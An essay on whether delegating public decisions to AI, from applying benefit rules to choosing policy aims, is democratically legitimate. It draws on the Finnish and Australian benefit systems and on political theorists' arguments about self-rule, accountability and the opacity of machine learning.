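# Delegating public decisions to AI and democratic legitimacy

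## What is delegated, and what makes a decision democratic

Delegating public decisions to AI means giving software the power to decide matters that elected politicians, or officials who answer to them, used to decide. Some of this is already routine. In Finland the national benefits agency, Kela, awards child benefit and maternity grants with no human input, and cancels a benefit when a register shows that the recipient has died. Elsewhere, software assesses evidence about a person's condition and calculates how much the state will pay. More capable AI has widened the range of decisions a government could delegate, and since October 2026 people have publicly disputed whether societies should delegate far more, up to and including the direction of policy.

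Delegation, in the strict sense, means giving another person, body or system the power to decide something while keeping some authority over that power. A minister who lets her department grant fishing licences has delegated, because she can change its instructions or take the power back. An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles a decision about people or policy. It need not involve machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. Kela doesn't use machine learning for its automated decisions. Its programs apply the legislation to undisputed facts, and each decision comes with a notice that a machine made it and instructions for appeal.

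It is hard to say how common such systems are, because official surveys mostly count any use of AI. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which draws on a survey of the organisation's mostly wealthy member states, found that 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Twenty-seven used it in public services and 13 in policymaking. The data cover 2023 and 2024, and Germany and the United States did not take part. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) summarises the official US inventory, which listed 3,611 uses in 2025, about half of them in operation or on trial, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Neither count separates chatbots from systems that refuse claims, and both may omit programs as simple as Kela's. About 20 percent of Kela's decision-making was automatic in February 2026, according to Andrew's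 Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), an English version of a Finnish news bulletin, and a new information system should raise that to about 80 percent.

### Applying rules, making rules, choosing aims

Public decisions are made at three levels, and a government can delegate decisions at one level without delegating those at the others. At the lowest level, someone applies a rule to a case, such as deciding whether a claimant qualifies for a disability benefit. At the next level, someone makes the rule that defines who qualifies. At the top, someone chooses the aims that the rules serve, such as whether the state should support people whose disability keeps them from working, how generously, and at whose expense.

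Political theorists who write on automation tend to think the level of the decision matters a great deal. Eva Erman, a political scientist interviewed for *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?* by the Swedish research institute IFFS, describes a sliding scale from legislation through policymaking to administrative decisions. She finds it very difficult to see how AI could legislate legitimately, and her working hypothesis is that each kind of decision may have its own standard. In *Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, Furendal argues that programs that follow written rules may be good enough for routine, low-stakes decisions, provided they are transparent and somebody answers for them. He thinks decisions that depend on value judgements, or that affect society widely, cannot be left entirely to machine learning without losing legitimacy.

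In practice, these levels overlap. For example, a parliament might pass a disability-benefit law that promises a monthly payment to anyone whose impairment leaves them with "substantially reduced functional capacity". That phrase comes from the statute behind Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which did not define it, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026).

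Without AI, authority passes down a chain. Voters elect members of parliament, who choose the aim and pass the act. The minister issues regulations, and the agency writes guidance on matters such as how to treat conditions that come and go. A caseworker reads the claimant's medical file, perhaps talks to her, and decides. Accountability runs back up the same chain. The claimant can ask the caseworker for reasons and appeal to a tribunal. The head of the agency answers to the minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the voters, who can elect people to change the act if they think the agency is mean or lax. The chain is imperfect, since one voter has almost no influence on one claim and two caseworkers may read the same file differently. But at each link, a person can give reasons to someone able to act on them.

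Now the agency buys a model trained on past claims. The model scores each file from 0 to 100, and the agency pays everyone who scores 60 or more. Formally, only the bottom link has changed. The act is still in force, and the minister is still responsible for the agency.

The act, however, does not mention the number 60. Suppose 100,000 people claim in a year and 5,000 of them score at least 55 but less than 60. Whoever sets the threshold at 60 instead of 55 has refused those 5,000 people and has in effect written a rule about what "substantially" means. If they chose 60 because the treasury wanted to reduce spending, they have also settled a question about aims. Training the model to minimise total errors also involves a policy choice, because it gives equal weight to wrongly refusing a claimant and wrongly paying one, and parliament may never have considered those errors equally bad. Caseworkers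 made thousands of choices like these, inconsistently. With a model, someone makes them once for everybody, possibly an engineer at a supplier whom neither the claimant nor the minister could name.

How far a delegation creeps upward like this depends on how much judgement the original rule requires. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to the Australian Senate, compares two imaginary laws. The first gives a benefit to anyone whom a certain database lists as a citizen. A computer can check the database faster than a clerk and at least as accurately. The second gives the benefit to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, so somebody has to judge how likely a given person is to become poor. *Automated decision making* (2025), official guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts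 Australia's federal bills, gives more examples of questions that require judgement, such as whether a person is "fit and proper", whether she has made reasonable efforts, and whether a course of action is in the public interest. When a bill lets a computer decide, Senate committees look at whether it covers decisions of this kind, and whether the system might apply fixed criteria where each case deserves a decision on its merits.

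Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability, 774,456 of them in March 2026. A government bill of May 2026 allowed the scheme's chief executive to have computer programs make decisions under it, including, as Brennan and colleagues read it, decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement. By 2024, 46 provisions in Australian statutes let a computer make decisions, but Brennan and colleagues knew of none that expressly covered discretionary ones. The bill also let the minister add further kinds of decision by legislative instrument, without a new act, which gave the minister part of parliament's power to choose what to delegate.

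The Australian Government's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026) described the power more modestly, as one for "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". It also reported a lower-house amendment that obliged the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The bill passed in August, according to Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026). The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), which summarises the last round of Senate amendments, lists none on automation.

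### When advice becomes decision

An official can use a model without delegating anything to it. If the software makes a recommendation and the caseworker decides, the caseworker still holds the power, like a judge who reads an expert's report. Governments often defend their systems on this ground, and they are sometimes right, depending on what the official can do with the recommendation.

Under an NDIS assessment model that the government announced in September 2025, a staff member interviews the disabled person using a tool, I-CAN version 6, which generates a support and funding plan. Staff had been able to amend such plans. According to Brennan and colleagues, they would lose that discretion and could only request a new assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson for the agency said the tool was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the assessments.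 Brennan and colleagues reply that it is the very definition of one. Their argument is stronger, because a person who supplies the inputs but cannot alter the output does not make the decision. Assessors in Australian aged care must already accept the result that their assessment tool generates, and by March 2026 its use had led to 834 requests for review.

The same thing can happen even when no rule forbids officials from overruling the model. Suppose the caseworker in the benefits agency has forty files a day and must write a justification only when she departs from the model's score. After a year, she may rarely depart from it. The law still names her as the decision-maker, but she can only repeat the score when a tribunal asks for her reasons. This can be a legal problem as well as a democratic one. The New South Wales ombudsman, quoted by Brennan and colleagues, warned in 2021 that the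 system's outputs are unlawful if a statute gives an official discretion and the official stops exercising it in practice.

An official who rarely overrules a model may still be making the decisions herself, because the model's advice may be good. A better test is whether she has the information, time and standing to disagree, and whether she does so when the model is plainly wrong.

Some agencies avoid the difficulty by automating some outcomes and not others. mygov.scot's *Automated decision making* explains that Social Security Scotland's computer makes an award when a claim meets the criteria and sends doubtful claims to a case worker, leaving refusals to people. Kela is less strict and automates some refusals, such as denying social assistance to a claimant who has not sent in bank statements.

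### Legitimacy, and what it is not

A person or body has democratic legitimacy when it has the right to make binding decisions because citizens, as equals, have authorised it and can hold it to account. Authorisation is the act, such as a statute or a vote, by which citizens or their representatives grant this power. Accountability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, divide accountability into steps: an actor provides information about what it did, others discuss it, and the actor may be sanctioned for misconduct. Sanctions are difficult to apply to software. Erman concludes that a human somewhere in the chain must be able to take the blame for a wrong decision.

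Legitimacy is often confused with legality, accuracy and fairness, which a good decision should also have. A dictatorship may follow its own laws, and an elected government may break them. In 2025, for example, Australia's ombudsman found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled people's income support under a partly automated system. Accuracy is also separate from legitimacy. Australian auditors estimated that between July 2021 and June 2024 an agency whose software calculates fortnightly pension rates underpaid pensioners by $1.33 billion and overpaid them by $3.67 billion. Those errors are a serious failure of competence, but they do not make the agency's authority illegitimate, and a foreign power that calculated every pension correctly would still have no right to set them. Fairness does not guarantee legitimacy either, since a model may treat similar cases more consistently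 than forty caseworkers do and still apply a threshold that nobody with authority chose.

The fourth is public acceptance, or perceived legitimacy. Many researchers call this simply "legitimacy", which causes confusion. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), for example, treats public perceptions of government AI as a critical factor in its legitimacy. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, separates theories about what a political system must do to deserve authority from research into whether citizens believe it has any. A survey can measure that belief but cannot establish whether the authority is deserved, since people may accept a ruler with no right to rule or reject a court that has the right to judge.

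Political scientists have a standard scheme for where the right to decide comes from. Fritz Scharpf divided the sources of legitimacy into input and output. Input legitimacy comes from participation, when citizens vote, argue and organise and the government responds. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work for the people they govern. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2012) added a third source, throughput, for the process of governing that happens between the two. It depends on how competent, accountable, transparent and open that process is. Schmidt ties the scheme to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input covers "of" and "by", output covers "for", and throughput adds government *with* the people.

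In the benefits agency, input is the election and the act, including any say disabled people had in drafting it. Throughput is the caseworker's reasons, the appeal, and the consistent application of the rules. Output is whether the money reaches the people who need it. A model could improve output while damaging throughput, and if its threshold amounts to a new rule, it also weakens input.

The part of the scheme most relevant to AI is whether strength in one kind of legitimacy can make up for weakness in another. Schmidt and Wood report that the literature often assumes it can between input and output. Good results may offset weak participation, and citizens who have approved a policy may forgive its poor results. Throughput differs because a good procedure cannot make up for missing participation or bad results, though a bad procedure can undermine both. Schmidt's example is the European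 Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured what the Commission had achieved and strengthened the case of those who already thought the European Union undemocratic.

If that is right, an agency that publishes a better audit of the model has not answered the complaint that no representative chose the threshold, because an audit improves throughput and the complaint is about input. A parliamentary vote on the threshold would address it. But Schmidt built her account for the European Union, and it depends partly on what citizens will accept, so it gives a reason to doubt that good procedure is enough but does not prove it insufficient.

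The popular objection that nobody elected the model fails whichever source of legitimacy one prefers. Nobody elected the caseworker it replaces either, or the judges who hear the appeal in most countries, or the central bankers whose interest rates affect the claimant's rent. Large democracies cannot run without such people. Their defenders say that a statute creates and limits each office, that officeholders must give reasons, and that elected representatives can change the office's powers. Perhaps a model cannot be accountable to citizens in this way, for some reason that does not apply to a civil servant. The objection should then rest on that reason rather than on the lack of an election.

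Delegation to AI may be undemocratic in kind, so that no statute, appeal or audit could fix it, or only by degree, so that the loss of democratic control depends on the level of the decision and the terms of the grant. If the loss is one of degree, the next question is whether compensating measures, meaning safeguards or powers added to make up for those that the delegation weakens, can restore the lost control. A person may think the loss is entirely a matter of degree and still believe that no measure now available would restore what the claimant and the voter have lost.

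## The view that citizens must decide for themselves

On one view, a society that lets AI make a public decision loses something that no appeal, audit or good result can restore, because democracy consists in people deciding for themselves. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Democracy is self-rule among equals.
2. A people rules itself only if citizens, or people answerable to them, make the binding decisions.
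3. An AI system is neither a citizen nor a person answerable to citizens.
4. So when an AI system makes a binding decision, that is not self-rule, however good the decision.

Suppose a model set the level of disability benefit, and five years later every citizen agreed that the level had been right. If democracy requires citizens to decide for themselves, setting the benefit this way was still undemocratic. The objection that models are inaccurate or biased is different, because engineers could in principle answer it by improving the model.

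The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity, who holds a chair in AI and democracy at the European University Institute, has defended this view in several works. In *Governance of Algorithms* (2025) he writes that the ultimate argument for democracy is "not epistemic, but decisional". He thinks democracies tend to make better decisions than other forms of government, but that their legitimacy comes from citizens' power to decide, "regardless of how well or poorly they use that power".

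Innerarity also argues that algorithms cannot choose the aims they pursue. His example is the system that assigns pupils to New York City's schools. It can give as many families as possible the school they prefer, or it can aim for a balanced social mix in each school. There are good reasons for both, and a city may want some of each. Innerarity thinks the people affected have to debate how much of one to give up for the other, and that an algorithm cannot replace that debate. *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (Innerarity, 2024), a report for UNESCO, concludes that it is up to people with democratic legitimacy to define society's objectives, and that citizens must always be able to reopen them.

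A government might try to get round this by working out what people want from their purchases, searches and movements, and then providing it. Innerarity calls this a "democracy of recommendations" and objects that it treats citizens as customers. People's purchases show what they want today, while politics lets them say what they would like to want, or that the country should change direction. Someone who drives to work every morning may still vote for a tax on driving. Innerarity also argues that predictions from past behaviour favour the status quo, because they rest on the assumption that the future will repeat the past.

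A better model would weaken that last complaint. It could interview each citizen for an hour about the driving tax, present the opposing arguments, and predict what she would conclude. Even so, predicting a vote is different from casting it. If a pollster who could predict a woman's vote perfectly filled in her ballot for her, she would have a grievance even though he had marked the candidate she preferred.

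### What AI cannot do and what it has no standing to do

Innerarity makes two arguments that people often treat as one. The argument from incapacity is that AI cannot judge aims. The argument from standing is that AI has no right to settle them for anybody else. Only the argument from incapacity depends on what AI can do.

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2023) focuses on AI's inability to handle politics. He describes this limit as "less normative than epistemological" and thinks it will hold however far the technology develops. He describes algorithms as following if-then rules, reducing the world to ones and zeros, ignoring context, and solving only problems that somebody has already defined, whereas politics is full of ambiguous situations, disputed goals and unforeseen events. He also appeals to the frame problem, the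 old difficulty in AI research of getting a machine to tell which facts matter in a given situation. He notes that a child can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures of one, while a machine needs an enormous number. He doesn't deny that a society could hand its politics to AI, but he predicts that it would get bad decisions on the questions that matter most.

This description is out of date for the general-purpose systems of 2026. Language models run on binary arithmetic, but that doesn't limit them to binary answers. They take requests in ordinary language, use context to interpret vague ones, and can point out that a question is badly put. A model asked about New York's schools can explain the conflict between preference and mixing, suggest compromises that nobody had listed, and recommend one. It can often recognize an unfamiliar object in a new picture after being shown two others,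 though only after training on an enormous number of other pictures.

In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview by the Catalan university UOC, Innerarity still maintains that machines lack common sense and need everything spelled out. He mentions a Dutch benefits system that treated mistakes by migrants with limited Dutch as fraud, and says a human would have understood immediately. That is a fair criticism of the system, but a current language model that read the migrants' letters would probably detect their trouble with Dutch too. Such models still make mistakes that few people would make. This is a good reason to test them thoroughly before an agency relies on them, but it doesn't show what AI will never be able to do.

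Part of the 2023 article's argument still holds. Innerarity argues there that politics begins when people have gathered the evidence, heard the experts and run the calculations, and it is still not clear what to do. If the remaining disagreement is about what matters, a more intelligent machine would not remove it. The machine could still choose, but it is hard to say what standing it would have to bind people who would have chosen differently.

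The claim that algorithms cannot choose aims is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that they cannot come up with aims, it is false, since a model can propose goals for disability policy and defend them against objections. These goals come from the model's training data and the company that trained it, just as a minister's goals come from her parents, her schooling and her party. This origin doesn't show that the goals aren't the model's own, nor does it determine who may impose them on others.

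Innerarity makes the argument from standing almost as an aside. He writes that even if algorithms could take over all decision-making, the legitimacy of their decisions would still depend on citizens' free political will. This is the better argument because it holds even if AI becomes as capable as its admirers predict. In politics, standing doesn't usually depend on ability. Voting in a Finnish parliamentary election, for example, requires Finnish citizenship but no knowledge of economics or arithmetic.

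### Why it should matter who decides

The argument from standing remains incomplete without a reason why citizens have the right to decide and an AI system doesn't. Replying that the law gives the vote to citizens would be circular, since the question is whether the law should give power to anything else.

One reason comes from Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University who accepts delegation but opposes political "shortcuts" that bypass citizens' own deliberation. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) says that a person defers blindly when she has no reason to expect the decision-maker to choose what she herself would choose if she thought about the matter with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who knows nothing about pension law can avoid doing so by picking the party that shares her values.

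Under Lafont's definition, even deferring to an AI because it is accurate can be blind. A citizen might study the evidence and conclude that an AI system is more likely than parliament to reach the correct decision on editing the genes of human embryos. Lafont discusses a similar case of what she calls blind deference, in which a citizen defers to majority votes because she thinks they tend to be correct. The correct decision might go against everything the citizen values, and she has agreed to obey it anyway.

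The citizen also cannot make the decision her own merely by believing it correct. Embryo editing might be permissible because it is harmless, or because its benefits outweigh serious risks to a few people, and these reasons commit her to different views on other subjects. Consenting freely to the delegation doesn't solve the problem either. Lafont compares citizens who do this to people who authorise a dictator, and who do not live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later.

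Yet Lafont's test is whether the decision-maker's values match the citizen's, regardless of what kind of thing the decision-maker is. A citizen with good evidence that a model shared her aims would be in much the same position as a voter with a like-minded party. In his reply to Lafont, *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (2020), the philosopher Robert Goodin points out that people can reasonably take account of others' judgements in many ways without deferring blindly. Relying on a well-understood AI system might be one of them.

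This opening is narrow because citizens disagree. A system that matches one person's values will clash with her neighbour's, and he has no reason to expect it to decide as he would. Lafont makes a similar point about trusting the majority on a randomly selected citizens' panel. In *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) also treats the absence of blind deference as a minimal condition of self-government, so a system could satisfy it and still be undemocratic. She also wants citizens to have equal and continuing opportunities to control decisions. Her argument is therefore strong against an AI system that decides for everybody by its own standards, but weaker against one whose standards citizens set and can change.

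Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks people have a claim against being anyone's social inferior, even when the superior treats them well, as a kind slaveholder might. Philip Pettit, who defends a rival ideal of freedom from domination, quotes Kolodny's ideal in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) as "having no other individual as master". On Kolodny's view, one reason to want democracy is that giving everyone an equal say keeps rulers from becoming superiors.

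The claim against inferiority doesn't apply to a superintelligent machine that rules people. Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, describes it as a claim against inferiority to "another natural individual". Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, adds that only natural individuals can be one another's inferiors or superiors, and that a solitary hermit has no master. By the same reasoning, people governed by a machine that nobody influenced more than anybody else would have no master either, though they might have many other complaints.

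Kolodny also considers the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's theory that social norms can dominate people even when no particular person does. As Kolodny reads her, norms that nobody controls dominate people only if they also leave some people with less power than others. So a machine with no one in charge might not dominate people under her theory either, if it governed everyone alike.

Kolodny's argument applies to real AI systems because they have owners. He writes that if some people have more opportunity than others to influence the structures everybody lives under, they have power over the rest. A company that trained the model used to set benefit levels would have such power, and so would a minister who alone could write the model's instructions. Kolodny thinks the natural remedy is to give people equal influence over the structure. For AI, that supports public control of the model rather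 than a ban.

Kolodny supports the second premise more directly when he discusses elected representatives. He says they may try to change voters' minds, but they must aim at something that counts as the people's will, and everyone must have an equal opportunity to influence the process that forms it. A policy that fails this test may be correct, and may even be what the representatives should adopt all things considered, but "it would not be democratic." Not all egalitarians agree that equality requires this. In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2024) doubts that Kolodny's defence of representative democracy is decisive and suggests that we stay open to other ways of reducing the hierarchy that political rule creates. If Sharp is right, the second premise needs more than equality to support it.

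In *Democracy and its critics*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1989) describes and criticizes guardianship, an old rival of democracy in which a specially qualified minority governs. In an essay adapted from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, he writes that guardians must have the moral knowledge to understand the public good, the instrumental knowledge to achieve it, and the virtue to pursue it. Much of the evidence for AI's abilities concerns instrumental knowledge. A model's accurate poverty forecasts, for example, are not evidence that it has the moral knowledge to decide how much poverty a society should tolerate.

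In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko attributes three arguments to Dahl and rejects them all. The first is that the people know as much about moral truth as any elite does. The second is that an elite that knew the moral truth would not act on it unless the people controlled that elite. The third is that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko answers that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

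Whether the arguments about moral knowledge and motive work against AI depends on what the AI is like. A model might come to reason about morality better than most voters, assuming there is a truth to reason about. It has no family to favor, but its makers may have interests of their own, and training may give it goals that nobody intended. The argument about who picks the elite holds up better. Somebody has to certify that the system is wise, and citizens who disagree about the good will disagree about which system is wise. But this shows only that citizens would have to choose their guardian, not that it would be wrong to have one. Dahl did worry about what happens after they choose. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival But Democracy* quotes a passage in which he wrote that a small group already held decisions over nuclear weapons, and that it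 was far from clear how the public could recapture control.

### The premises at the three levels

Whether the premises are true depends on what the AI system decides: how a rule applies, what the rule is, or which aims the rule serves.

The first premise fits the choice of aims best. When parliament decides how generously to support people whose disability keeps them from working, and at whose expense, citizens are deciding through their representatives what sort of society to have. By the time a clerk checks whether a claimant has sent in her bank statements, citizens have already exercised most of their self-rule. Equality still matters there, because the clerk has some power over the claimant, but software might do better in this respect, since it cannot take pleasure in having power over her. The premise's two ideals, self-rule and equality, are also separable in theory. Kolodny, who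 cares a great deal about equality, doubts that belonging to a self-governing polity is valuable in itself.

The second premise depends on what it means to make a decision. Finland's representatives seem to have decided to pay child benefit, even though Kela's software awards it. A claimant may also have more reason to trust the software to follow the act than to trust a tired clerk to do so, so her deference is not blind in Lafont's sense.

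Whether someone answerable to citizens made a rule depends on how it was chosen. If an engineer chose the disability model's threshold and no minister knew what it meant, nobody answerable to citizens made the rule. But a minister did make it if she compared the threshold with a lower one, saw how many more people would lose their claims, and defended her choice in parliament. The premise applies fully to aims, since the software then has no earlier decision to carry out.

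The third premise is true of software at every level, because no model can lose a seat or a salary. But the conclusion follows only if the software makes the decision with no answerable person behind it. When a program checks bank statements, the head of the agency can read the rule, test the program against it and correct mistakes. This is harder with machine learning. *Let Siri or Alexa vote for us?* (Innerarity, 2022) notes that learning systems do not follow pre-programmed rules, which makes the chain of legitimacy and accountability harder to trace. If a minister says that a model chose between aims and that she takes responsibility, she can answer for delegating the choice. She can answer for the choice itself only if she made it, by weighing the aims herself while free to reject the model's advice.

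### Judges, civil servants and fellow citizens

The obvious objection is that if self-rule requires citizens to decide for themselves, then courts and benefits agencies are undemocratic too. If citizens may delegate decisions to people they did not elect, it is unclear why they may not delegate them to software.

Defenders of the argument reply that officials are fellow citizens who have to answer for what they do, whereas software has no stake in the country and can't be punished. A judge lives under the laws she interprets. She publishes her reasons, a higher court can overrule her, and most countries have some procedure for removing her if she takes bribes. A caseworker has a manager who can discipline her.

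The point about fellow citizens is weaker than it looks. A benefits agency can employ a foreign resident to process claims without making the benefits system any less democratic. If Kolodny is right, a human caseworker even creates a problem that software doesn't, because she can be a claimant's social superior, and her power therefore needs limits. Citizenship matters more when the decision is about aims. Most people would object if a foreign expert, however honest, chose their country's priorities, and they could reasonably say that the choice belongs to the people who will live with it.

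The stronger part of the reply is that officials are answerable for their decisions, but this doesn't distinguish them from software as clearly as its defenders need. A minister can lose her job over a bad model, just as she can over a badly run department, and some judges and central bankers answer to very few people. For routine decisions, software may differ from a clerk only in degree.

The objection that this view holds AI to a stricter standard than people has much less force when the decision is about aims, because democracies do not officially let clerks or judges choose them. A central bank may set interest rates, but a statute or treaty typically tells it what to pursue. A constitutional court can strike down a law, but it does so under a constitution that it did not write. These bodies often stretch their mandates, and people criticise them for it on democratic grounds. No ordinary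 official has an open-ended power to decide a society's aims, so denying that power to AI applies the same standard to both.

### If the argument holds only for aims

The argument is therefore strong against letting AI choose aims and weak against letting it apply clear rules. Even if it holds only for aims, it applies to the largest proposals. On this view, letting AI decide whether the state supports disabled people at all, or how to weigh their needs against schools and defence, would be undemocratic however good the model was. So would a handover, which would give AI lasting authority over the direction of society. But Kela could go on paying child benefit automatically, and a parliament could ask AI for proposals as long as it was really able to reject them.

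The conclusion also applies to some decisions that look technical but involve a choice between aims, such as how to weigh wrongly refused claims against wrongly paid ones. In New York, representatives would have to decide how to weigh families' preferences against mixing, and the software could then assign the pupils. A simple program may contain a few such choices, which a committee could debate in an afternoon, but a large model trained on past claims may contain thousands that nobody has written down. Parliament might then set limits on the results, such as a maximum share of eligible people the agency may wrongly refuse. This would restore some control, but only over the aims parliament had thought of.

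Innerarity's practical advice is more consistent with this narrower conclusion than with a ban. He expects governments to automate more and more decisions, and he describes audits, explanations and the power to contest a decision as ways for the people to exercise their sovereignty over algorithms. In the interview with UOC, he asks for explicit human intervention, including political intervention, throughout an AI system's life cycle. These recommendations suggest that he thinks at least some automated decisions can be made democratically legitimate.

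Even where the argument succeeds, it shows that a delegation is undemocratic, not necessarily that it is wrong. Lafont accepts that blind deference may be beneficial, and Kolodny accepts that representatives should sometimes act undemocratically. Someone who believed that only AI could prevent a catastrophe might accept every premise and still favour handing decisions over to it. She would have to defend the handover by its results and admit that the people had stopped governing themselves.

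## The view that public decisions need reasons citizens can examine

On this view, a public decision is legitimate only if citizens can know the reasons behind it and judge whether they are good. Political theorists call this requirement publicity. It matters most for courts and agencies, which apply rules to particular people. The argument that citizens must decide for themselves is weakest there, so someone could accept software deciding benefit claims and still object if nobody can find out why it refused one.

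### Three conditions for a legitimate decision

Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari base their version of the argument on the work of the American philosopher Thomas Christiano. He holds that institutions should advance everyone's interests equally, and that people should be able to see that they do. People disagree about justice, make mistakes about it and misjudge one another's interests. A citizen of ordinary intelligence who makes a reasonable effort should therefore be able to check whether an official treated everyone fairly, rather than having to rely on her assurance.

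Christiano applies this mainly to parliaments. He thinks agencies and courts have authority because they carry out what parliament decided and protect citizens' equality. Beckman and his co-authors infer that when an agency or court uses machine learning, its decision is legitimate if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It serves the ends of the democratic lawmaker.
2. It rests on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case.
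3. The people subject to it have access to those reasons.

Some proponents of this view distinguish publicity from transparency. Transparency gives citizens the information they need to take part in making laws, while publicity protects them when officials apply those laws to them. An agency could publish its minutes, budget and source code without telling a claimant why it rejected her claim.

A very accurate model might serve parliament's ends and still fail the other two conditions. Beckman and his co-authors compare such a model to a judge who convicts a defendant on a coin toss. Even if the defendant is guilty, the judge has not convicted him for the right reason.

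### Why a score may not be a reason

They argue that machine learning decisions are hard to justify with reasons because the system classifies a case by its similarity to other cases. The police can fine a driver because they measured her speed and it was over the limit, but not because she drives a sports car, even if sports car drivers speed more often.

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis claims disability benefit. On good days she walks to the shops, and on bad days she can't get out of bed. The agency's model, trained on past claims, gives her a score of 57, three points below the threshold. The score measures roughly how closely her file resembles the files that caseworkers approved, not what she can do. The model also repeats the caseworkers' mistakes, so if they tended to disbelieve people whose symptoms come and go, it will give such people low scores. Beckman and his co-authors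 make a similar point about models that predict reoffending, which learn only from the reoffenders the police caught.

Officials also generalise, as when a customs officer searches every young man travelling alone because of a pattern rather than anything a particular man did. Beckman and his co-authors accept that such profiling also violates publicity, but they think machine learning makes the problem worse. A model can use any feature in the data, whereas profiling mostly uses socially obvious ones such as race or sex. People can also find out what a profile contains and object to it, but a model may leave them unable to tell which correlations counted against them. Programs like Kela's, which follow rules that people wrote, avoid both problems because anyone who can read the rules can compare them with the statute.

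The objection to statistical reasons goes too far if it rules out every inference from other people's cases. A neurologist who reports that a patient with certain scans will probably have trouble walking is relying on what happened to other patients, and nobody thinks this makes her report irrelevant. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the question in the statute, so the scans count and a postcode doesn't, even if both predict caseworkers' decisions equally well. A general-purpose language model can also apply the words of the statute to the facts in the woman's file, instead of comparing her file with old ones. So a bare score doesn't give a relevant reason, but other uses of machine learning can.

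### Danaher on government by algorithm

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, makes a broader argument. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. Machines don't have to seize power for this to happen. He separates two worries about such systems. One is that they collect people's data in secret, which is a matter of privacy. The other, which he thinks has had less attention and may be more serious, is that they work in ways people can't understand. His argument about understanding is short:

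1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and comprehension.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of the procedures.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. Everyone knows the purpose is to save space and time, but no worker could find anything without the algorithm's directions. He fears that public decisions will also come to depend on systems people don't understand. An agency begins with a system its staff can follow, then adds others on top of it, and after some years nobody can tell how they work together.

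Danaher considers a program that picks out likely tax evaders and argues that citizens need to know more than its purpose. If the state is to respect them as equals while coercing them, they must be able to examine the factors the program uses, though not in the finest detail. This seems right for the woman with multiple sclerosis, because knowing that the model identifies people with a serious impairment doesn't help her find out whether it took her bad days into account.

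Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and results, and that better results or less biased procedures may be worth some loss of comprehension. He therefore does not conclude that governments should get rid of opaque systems. His argument treats opacity as a drawback to weigh against these benefits, while the three conditions of Beckman and his co-authors look more like a test that a decision either passes or fails.

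### What opacity hides, and from whom

Beckman and his co-authors list several kinds of opacity, which hide different things from different people. The easiest to understand is legal. The supplier of the benefits model may treat it as a trade secret. The woman and her lawyer then can't learn that, say, the number of hospital visits counts heavily, because the people who know have no duty to tell them. In Wisconsin, a judge cited a risk score from a proprietary program called COMPAS when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, and neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had calculated it.

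A public body that buys AI from outside may not know the reasons for its own decisions. *The contractual vacuum* points out that the body stays formally responsible for these decisions even though their factual basis lies outside it. The article also describes a case in which the District Court of The Hague ruled against a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud because the system's interference with private life was not transparent or foreseeable enough.

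Technical opacity prevents everybody, including the supplier, from seeing why a model gave a particular result. A neural network stores what it has learned as a vast number of numerical weights, which people can't read as they would read a rule. Engineers can measure how often the model agrees with caseworkers, but they can't learn from this why it gave this woman 57. Beckman and his co-authors add that researchers don't have a good theory of why these systems work as well as they do. Even if a court ordered the supplier to publish every weight, the woman still wouldn't know why she was refused.

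A third problem is that few people understand machine learning. A minister who hears that the model is 95 percent accurate may not think to ask whether most of the errors fall on people with fluctuating conditions. If she doesn't ask, parliament and the voters won't find out. Caseworkers may not know when to distrust the model either, because models can fail in ways that people wouldn't. An official who misreads one line of a medical letter usually makes a small mistake, while a trivial change in the input can sometimes alter a model's output completely. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* describes the complaints of people who are adversely affected as "fire alarms" that help to correct a system, but nobody will complain if neither the woman nor her caseworker can recognise a mistake.

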